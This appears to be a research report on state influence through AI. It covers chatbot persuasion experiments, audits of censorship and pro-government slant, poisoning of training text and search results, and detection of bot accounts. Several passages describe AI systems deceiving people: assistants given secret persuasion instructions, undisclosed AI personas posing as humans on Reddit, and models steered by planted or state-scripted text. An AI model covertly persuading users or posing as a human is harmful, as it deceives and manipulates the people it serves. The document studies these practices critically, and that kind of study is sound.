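As in the British experiments, the models persuaded people mainly with facts. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that factual arguments were more effective than talk about personality traits. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the results may not apply to an ordinary campaign.

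*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos in experiments from late 2024 and early 2025. With newer models, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies, whose results varied widely, and found too little evidence to say whether models or people persuade better overall.

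In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set a harder test by comparing models with people of proven skill at persuasion. Crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the models by about 14. Debaters who then practised against the model and studied its methods still trailed it by about 4 points.

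Participants could also give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The model's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in around a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the trained debaters. Marta would not pass as a retired schoolteacher if she answered a Facebook comment with 300 words of statistics in under a second. To stay convincing, she has to give up most of the model's advantage over a skilled person, though she still costs far less than a debating champion.

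### Why studies of personalisation disagree

The best-known evidence that personal data makes conversation more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated online about topics such as school uniforms, each arguing an assigned side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing the person closer to its side. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly more or less persuasive than people. The same information did not measurably help human opponents.

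Many readers took this as proof that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but showing that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, not with human opponents. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues put the gain at 49% higher odds, with a range of uncertainty from slightly below zero to 128%, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

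Other studies measured how people reacted to messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, showed people political messages that matched or clashed with their ideology. People rated the matching messages as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. Liberals would naturally react this way to a liberal message, so the results don't show that the messages changed anyone's opinion. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how persuasive it is.

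*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, describes a stricter test by Hackenburg and Margetts. GPT-4 wrote political messages using up to nine facts about each reader, but on average these messages were no more persuasive than one well-written generic message.

| Study | What the model used | What the researchers measured | Compared with | Result |
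|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Political ideology | Rated persuasiveness, willingness to donate | Messages that clashed with the reader's ideology | Matching messages did better |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | Agreement after a debate | Human opponents | 81% higher odds |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six personal facts | Agreement after a debate | GPT-4 without the facts | Not significant |
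| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine personal facts | Opinion after reading a message | A good generic message | No average gain |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons, personal facts | Opinion after a conversation | The same kind of conversation without the data | 0.43 points more |

The results seem to conflict partly because the studies compare personalised material with different things. It persuades more than a badly matched message or an untrained person, but little or no more than a good generic argument. A true effect of around half a point would also explain why the stricter studies find either a small effect or none, because only the largest has enough participants to detect an effect of that size.

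Even without data about a person in advance, a model can adapt to what they write in a conversation. Marta can respond to what the farmer says about his mother without knowing his age or party. The 0.43 points are therefore only the added effect of giving the model a file on the farmer when he already explains himself in the chat. This adaptation may partly explain why conversation persuades much more than a written message, although the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the extra time and facts. In trials where chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the model also responded to each person's stated reasons.

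A file on someone might be more useful for choosing whom to approach. An operator could use GoLaxy's profiles of Taiwanese politicians, for example, to decide whom to contact and when. None of these experiments tested that use.

### An undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing hidden personas on the public. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them. Some comments responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

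In a draft paper, the researchers reported that personalised comments won a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters. Personal data again made almost no difference.

The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. The models wrote comments as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics commission had reviewed a plan to use arguments from general values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. They told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They argued that asking for consent would have ruined the test and that a person had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied that OpenAI had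 studied persuasion with a copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish.

The draft's results are weaker evidence than they appear. People who post on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, which few people in a valley's Facebook group have done. Deltas are public, and posters may award them for a good argument or out of politeness. No one asked the posters a month later what they thought. The human rate of 3% covers all comments, including hurried ones, so the comparison isn't between equal efforts. The draft was also never published or peer reviewed. Still, the experiment shows that AI comments with invented biographies could win over some people on a forum where members argue for fun.

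### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A newer experiment tested hidden persuasion on people who had consented to a study and knew they were talking to a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid registered American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly split 3,160 users into two groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other group used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

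The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

After five weeks, only a third of users had come across a hidden argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home page to give the assistant more openings, but 40% of users still never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did barely changed their views. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many openings did not change their views any more than the rest.

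Timing explains part of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes. Among users who had given the assistant a chance to act on its hidden instructions in the last 24 hours, the effect of those instructions was 0.099, about three times the overall figure but still far below 0.36.

The users were also slightly more likely than others to call the assistant biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This would worry a company more than a government whose citizens have to use its chatbot, for example to file their taxes.

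The study may overstate the effect of hidden arguments. Many Americans have no firm view on basic income, and the researchers paid people for at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer such arguments. The study may also understate the effect, because the researchers kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade.

### What the laboratory leaves out

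Survey experiments pay people for their attention. In the 2026 tests by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing a reservoir with a stranger on Facebook. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. People who do raise politics tend to have firm opinions already, as did the people who saw most of the Russian Internet Research Agency's posts.

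The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A ministry that wants support in a referendum would have to talk to people shortly before the vote, or keep talking to them.

In most of these experiments, nobody argued against the persuader. Outside the laboratory, the farmers' association would answer the ministry's claims, as would a newspaper, a relative and perhaps the association's own chatbot. A government that controls the press can suppress some of these replies, so the laboratory results may apply better to its citizens than to voters in Canada, though none of these experiments tested this.

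Knowing that they are talking to a machine seems to make little difference to how much people are persuaded. In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, chatbots that said they were human and chatbots that said they were AI were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. If this holds elsewhere, Marta's false identity does little to make her arguments more persuasive, but it gets her into the valley's group and adds to the appearance of agreement among neighbours, which none of these one-to-one experiments tested.

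### From a million contacts to 300 changed answers

Suppose the ministry's personas contact a million people, 1% of them have a conversation, and the conversation raises support for the dam by 3 percentage points. Then 10,000 people would have a conversation, and about 300 more of them would support the dam.

It is realistic to assume that 1% of people who see an advertisement for a chatbot will talk to it. When Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) sent at least two messages.

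| Change to the example | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| 1% converse, 3-point shift | 300 |
| 0.1% converse | 30 |
| 10% converse | 3,000 |
| 1-point shift | 100 |
| 20-point shift, as newer models achieved in a survey | 2,000 |
| 3-point shift, 40% of it left after a month | 120 |
| 3-point shift, 15% of it left after ten months | 45 |

Doubling any of the numbers doubles the result, so the number that can vary most matters most. Better models could perhaps multiply the shift in opinion by six or seven. The share of people who converse can be a hundred times higher on a service they already use than in response to a stranger's message.

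Chen and colleagues used similar arithmetic to estimate the cost of persuading a voter, assuming that 5 percentage points of a chatbot's effect would last. Recruiting an unpaid participant through Meta advertisements and running the model cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people on a survey site instead lowered this to $48. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for ordinary video advertising, based on $50 per thousand views and a lasting effect of 0.05 points.

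That comparison favours the chatbot. The researchers assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their laboratory effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, and that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. They acknowledge both assumptions. Using the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Conversations through Meta would cost $148 per persuaded voter if they worked half as well on people who had not signed up for a study. Scale is also limited because the survey site had only about 110,000 active American users.

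A weak argument can change more answers than a much stronger one if it reaches more people. An advertisement with an effect of 0.05 points changes about 500 answers if a million people watch it, more than the 300 in the ministry's example. If a million people used an assistant like the one Velez and colleagues built, a 1-point shift would change about 10,000 answers, though their estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero. The assistant's hidden arguments were weak, but it did not need to seek out users.

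## Can a state shape what general-purpose chatbots say, and how is that found out?

A general-purpose chatbot already has the audience that Marta would have to find. A government can try to change its answers through rules for domestic developers, state media that ends up in training text, or pages planted for chatbots to find. There is good evidence that rules and state media affect answers, and much weaker evidence that planted pages do.

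### How an audit works

Outsiders can rarely see a company's training text or the instructions it gives its chatbot, so researchers audit the chatbot by asking it questions and comparing the answers.

Suppose researchers suspect a ministry of influencing what a chatbot says about the ministry's dam. A favourable answer proves little, since the dam may be a good idea. The researchers therefore ask paired questions that differ in one respect. They ask about the dam in the national language and in English, and then about a similar dam in another country. They put the same questions to models from other countries for comparison, and add some harmless questions about the valley to check whether the chatbot knows little about it. If the chatbot praises only the ministry's dam, and mainly in the national language, the cause probably has something to do with that country.

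Researchers also have to repeat each question, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a false answer 5% of the time, a researcher who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. Asking 32 times gives about an 81% chance of seeing the false answer at least once. But repetition doesn't make up for a short list of questions, because a thousand answers to ten questions are evidence only about those ten.

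People then label the answers, ideally without knowing which model or language each one came from. If two people label the same answers, the researchers can check how much the result depends on who did the labeling.

The labels need to distinguish refusals, omissions and false statements. Asked about protests in the valley, a chatbot might decline to discuss them, describe the dam without mentioning the protests, or state that nobody protested. A refusal at least suggests to users that they should look elsewhere, while a smooth answer that omits the protests gives them no reason to. If a company trained its model to change the subject instead of refusing, the refusal rate would fall, but users would learn no more than before.

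### Rules for domestic developers

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe measures that China brought into force in August 2023. Under these measures, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia.

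A company can comply by removing text before training, by training the model to decline certain questions, or by adding a separate filter that blocks questions and answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, infer the source of a refusal from its form, assuming that an error message or identical stock reply comes from a filter and that a refusal in varying words comes from training. The difference matters abroad because a filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that service, while anything trained into an open-weight model comes with every copy.

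Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five from elsewhere on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events and people that China's government was known to censor, along with 30 less sensitive topics. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

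Ranking the models by refusals alone would make DeepSeek look far more informative than it was. Its answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for BaiChuan and 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. If the refusal and inaccuracy rates are both shares of all responses, DeepSeek gave completely wrong answers to roughly a third of the questions it answered, and BaiChuan to about a fifth.

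Other explanations account for some of the gap but probably not most of it. If Chinese companies had weaker models or less relevant training text, their models should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap there was much smaller. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training text plays some part, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive because ChatGLM also had academic origins, and they do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

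In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the political logic behind refusals by giving ten models the same requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. King and colleagues attributed similar priorities to Chinese leaders, arguing that they fear protest more than complaint.

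The models did not follow those priorities exactly, because they also refused some requests for criticism that had nothing to do with organising anyone. When asked in Chinese, they tended to deflect rather than refuse. An audit that identified refusals by stock phrases and short length, as Pan and Xu's did, would probably miss many of these deflections.

The US government has tested DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one model, DeepSeek V3.1, repeated such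 narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. These rates are still fairly low, and most of DeepSeek's answers did not repeat the Party's claims.

CAISI is not neutral, since it is instructed to assess "adversary" AI and the commerce secretary announced its result as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Its test looked for Chinese narratives and used American models for comparison, so it could not have revealed an American slant. Still, its finding about DeepSeek agrees with what university researchers found independently.

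CAISI's later test of another Chinese model shows that answers can depend heavily on the language of the question, so an audit in one language can miss talking points that appear in another. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

### Russian assistants

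Evidence from Russia is less consistent. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models for information about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and analysed more than 156,000 answers. The Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often. The study also counted omissions, such as leaving out a well-known accusation of war crimes. It treated a fact as omitted if a model left it out but enough of the other models mentioned it. This is a practical way to find omissions without a complete biography of every figure, but it can't detect omissions that nearly all the models share.

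Yandex, Russia's largest search company, runs a chatbot called Alice. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports an audit in which the Policy Genome project asked six chatbots seven questions based on Russian propaganda. Alice refused to answer in English, mostly refused or repeated the Kremlin's position in Ukrainian, and mainly repeated the Kremlin's position in Russian. When asked in English whether the massacre of civilians in Bucha had been staged, Alice first gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a message that it could not respond. A separate filter probably checked the answer after the model had written it.

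The same audit found that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers and gave misleading facts in another 14%. The audit used seven questions, so these percentages correspond to two answers and one answer, respectively.

In July 2026, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) asked Alice and four other chatbots nine questions in English. Alice initially declined three, about who started the war and who was responsible for it and for its continuation. It answered the rest without following the official line, and called the conflict a war instead of a "special military operation". Russia Matters asked each question only once, and the two audits differ in language, date and questions, so Alice may have changed between them or may answer more openly in English.

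The government also doesn't necessarily want chatbots to refuse. In 2024, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council complained that Alice and a rival assistant would not answer questions about Bucha or the status of occupied Donetsk and Luhansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). The companies may have decided that refusing was safer than giving an answer that might displease someone, but this official wanted the assistants to give the state's position.

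### State media in the training text

State control of the press can influence even a foreign company's chatbot, because the web text that developers collect to train it includes official wording. Censorship adds to the effect by removing criticism from the web.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, followed this process in six linked studies. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages shared with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known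 government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copies.

CulturaX is public, but companies keep their training data secret. The researchers therefore gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording.

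Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by giving Llama 2, an open-weight model, additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. This is the strongest causal evidence for the training-text explanation, but the model was small and its original training included little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could change it more easily than they could change a commercial model.

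Because the researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, they compared answers in two languages. A model asked in Chinese draws more on Chinese text, so state media should affect its Chinese answers most. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, unlabelled and translated into the same language, and picked the one more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions that did not concern China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. The pattern also held for real users' questions, although a language model judged those answers.

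Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, even without government scripts. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because scripted text had a greater effect than other Chinese text in the Llama experiment. Waight and colleagues also looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because countries with restricted media differ from the others in many ways besides censorship, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

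The models in the original audits are now old, but Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on 2026 models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed more of the state media phrases than the older ones did.

The dam ministry needs patience but little technical skill to take this route. If every newspaper in the country copies its press releases, and few people abroad write in the country's language, much of what a model learns about the dam will come from the ministry.

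### Pages published for chatbots to find

When a chatbot searches the web, it adds the text of a few pages to the user's question and writes an answer based on both. A government that gets its own pages into those search results can influence an answer within days, without waiting for a company to train a new model.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency, traced its administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its main English sites had only about 955 visitors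 a month. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, concluded that the network probably exists to feed AI models. Schroeder and colleagues treat it as evidence that LLM grooming is already under way.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of responses, gave no useful answer in 18%, and corrected them in 48%.

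Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, where 5% of chatbot answers supported a false claim. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, repeating each question four times per chatbot in both Britain and Switzerland. People labelled all the answers by hand.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
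| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The last row suggests that the two audits differ more in what the chatbots did with the network's pages than in how often those pages turned up. Question wording probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which falsely assumes that he did, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard's three question styles produced 150 responses each, and 151 of the 450 repeated a false claim. Without a breakdown by style, readers can't tell how many of those were responses to questions asked in good faith.

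NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas the later study scored answers by whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. Wording and scoring don't fully explain the different results. Both audits included a question about whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots said they had. The later test was run on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published a report online correcting some of these claims, which may have improved the search results.

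A repeated claim also doesn't show that the chatbot got it from Pravda. Only 56 of the chatbot responses in NewsGuard's test linked to the network, so at least 95 of the 151 that repeated a false claim did not, although two of the chatbots never cite sources.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links in their audit appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in the 96 answers to broad questions that mainstream journalists had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Two thirds of the links that did not support a false claim came with a warning about the claim or its source. The researchers conclude that most users would seldom see this material.

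That is good evidence that the network had little effect on answers to ordinary questions in English. It is weaker evidence against deliberate grooming, because a government can create a data void by inventing a story. If the story is about a laboratory that doesn't exist, for example, no reliable outlet will have written about it, so a chatbot may find only the pages planted to spread the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but argue that the Pravda sites copy content indiscriminately. They tested only English, and gaps are probably more common in languages with fewer news outlets.

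Other audits give different rates because they count different things. Riddle reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to related sources in 18% of answers, a much wider category than links to one network. The question's language made little difference in this audit, but its subject and wording mattered. The Insider reports that answers about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO cited Russian sources 28.5% of the time, compared with 10% or less for war crimes and refugees. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often in answer to manipulative questions as to neutral ones. A person who already believes a false story is therefore more likely to get an answer that supports it.

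### Why a slanted answer doesn't prove intent

An audit shows how a chatbot answers, but the same slant can have several causes. A chatbot's answers may favour a government because a regulator required it, because the developer chose a cautious policy, or because most of the available text came from that government. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was probably unintentional, because Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers. Fortune (2026) notes that the study does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies. Companies also cause slants. xAI acknowledged that a change to its software had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic.

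Evidence of intent usually comes from documents or people involved. China's 2023 measures state openly what the government wants from its developers. The Pravda network's purpose is harder to establish. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but he had reason to exaggerate, and it doesn't show why TigerWeb built the network's sites. Another possible motive for publishing millions of unread articles is to impress whoever pays for them.

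Intent is clearer in Israel's case. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered with the US Justice Department as working on Israel's behalf. Its filing describes a $6 million contract, mostly for social media material aimed at young Americans. The work also included websites and other content meant to influence how chatbots such as ChatGPT framed their answers. Unlike TigerWeb, the firm disclosed its client, but a person reading a chatbot's answer would probably not know about either company's work.

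The filing is evidence of what Israel paid for, but an audit would have to establish whether the chatbots' answers changed. Auditors would need to compare answers to the same questions from before and after the contract began. They would also need answers on unrelated subjects from the same dates, because companies update their models often and a change in tone might have nothing to do with the new websites. Finally, they would have to check which pages the chatbots cited. If the answers became more favourable to Israel but never drew on the firm's sites, the contract would be a poor explanation for the change.

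## Can a single account or text reveal that a machine is behind it?

The moderator of the valley's Facebook group, who doubts that Marta is a retired schoolteacher, has only one profile and a few dozen comments to go on, whereas auditors can question a public chatbot as often as they like. Software can score the profile and comments for signs of automation, and it has become much more accurate since 2020. But its best results come from long texts or from bots that were easy to spot, and nearly everyone in the moderator's group is genuine.

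### Scoring an account

An account classifier is a program trained to tell automated accounts from human ones. Its developers start with accounts that people have sorted into bots and humans, and describe each one with numbers called features. Some features come from the profile, such as the account's age and whether it has a photograph. Others measure timing (how often it posts, and at what hours), network (how many accounts it follows for each one that follows it) or language (hashtags, sentence length, repeated phrases). A training program finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups, and the finished classifier gives any new account a score. Users choose the score above which they will call an account a bot.

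Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared kinds of features on 2,432 Twitter accounts. Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier that used only account history and profile details reached 0.977, while one that used only the biography and a sample post reached 0.830. Katyal argues that history is the better guide because an operator can easily rewrite text with a language model but can't change an account's creation date.

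The dataset makes this approach look better than it is, though. Nearly half of its human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and the humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day. Few ordinary users are that popular, so a classifier trained on these accounts might well mistake an ordinary person for a bot.

Social scientists ran into a similar problem with Botometer, for years their most popular bot classifier. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They included easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and openly declared bots. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, an estimate of the share on Twitter, and applied a threshold from an earlier study. Botometer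 missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. When the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Most of the wrongly flagged politicians had posted little.

Botometer's scores also drifted, and 27% of the newly collected bots crossed the threshold at least once in the three months. Its developers released a better version in 2020, so these error rates are out of date.

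### What gave the fox8 botnet away

Language models then gave bots much better text. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Operators who post the model's output unread will sometimes post a refusal. The search found 9,112 accounts, but most were probably innocent, since 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

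Some of the other accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which was unrelated to the news outlet at fox8.com. Yang and Menczer used those links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. It mainly promoted cryptocurrency, and nothing connects it to a government, but researchers still use it as a benchmark because it was a real operation.

Each account was fairly convincing on its own. Most were over seven years old, so a classifier that relied on age would miss them. They had selfies stolen from other people and a plausible mix of posts, replies and reposts. Botometer, which uses more than 1,000 features, identified almost none of them as bots.

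Careless posting exposed the accounts, which had published 1,205 tweets that revealed the model. Four fifths of these tweets were refusals to write something harmful. The remaining evidence came from comparing the accounts, which followed each other in suspiciously regular numbers and promoted websites registered within two days of each other. Comparing accounts is a separate method of detection, which a moderator looking only at Marta cannot use.

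Yang and Menczer also tried software that recognises AI text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the tweets scores near zero. A detector that OpenAI later withdrew separated bots from humans fairly well in a test set that was half bots. But the threshold used in that test flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60 out of 100.

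### Detectors built for language-model accounts

Newer classifiers do much better on fox8. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines profile, behaviour and text, classified 98.5% of its test accounts correctly. It also scored 97.5% on BotSim-24, a set of simulated accounts run by language models, where several older detectors did little better than guessing. But a version that used only profile information scored 99% there, probably because the simulated profiles shared some quirk that a real campaign might not have. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks often inflate performance, and recommends testing detectors on later events, on other platforms and against genuine people who post a lot.

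Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a harder training set in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They used open-weight models to summarise a real Reddit or Telegram user from earlier messages, then to write a reply that the user might have posted in a particular discussion. They repeated this for 6,326 users in 17 languages and trained several detectors on the resulting pairs of real and imitated messages.

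Their detectors reached an AUC of about 0.97 on single messages from the same collection, but only about 0.72 on single fox8 tweets. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised the best fox8 result to 0.99, and 20 messages were enough for about 0.97. The moderator would do better to score Marta's last 20 comments together than to judge any one of them alone. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that fox8 contains early bots whose own tweets had exposed them, and that imitations were harder to detect when the model was larger or had more of the user's past conversations.

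### Statistical traces in the text

The simplest text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Language models favor likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than human writing. Binoculars compares scores from two related models, which partly corrects for subjects on which anyone's writing would be predictable. Trained detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram instead learn from many examples of human and machine writing.

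General-purpose chatbots can now detect AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram also caught 97%, with no false flags. But the documents averaged 751 words, whereas the pro-Marcos comments in the Philippines were limited to ten words.

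Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why short text is much harder to classify. Statistical detectors average a score over all the tokens in a passage. An average over 200 tokens is fairly steady, but over ten it can be high or low by chance, just as ten coin tosses quite often give seven heads while 200 tosses almost never give 140. The random spread shrinks with the square root of the length, so halving the spread takes four times as much text.

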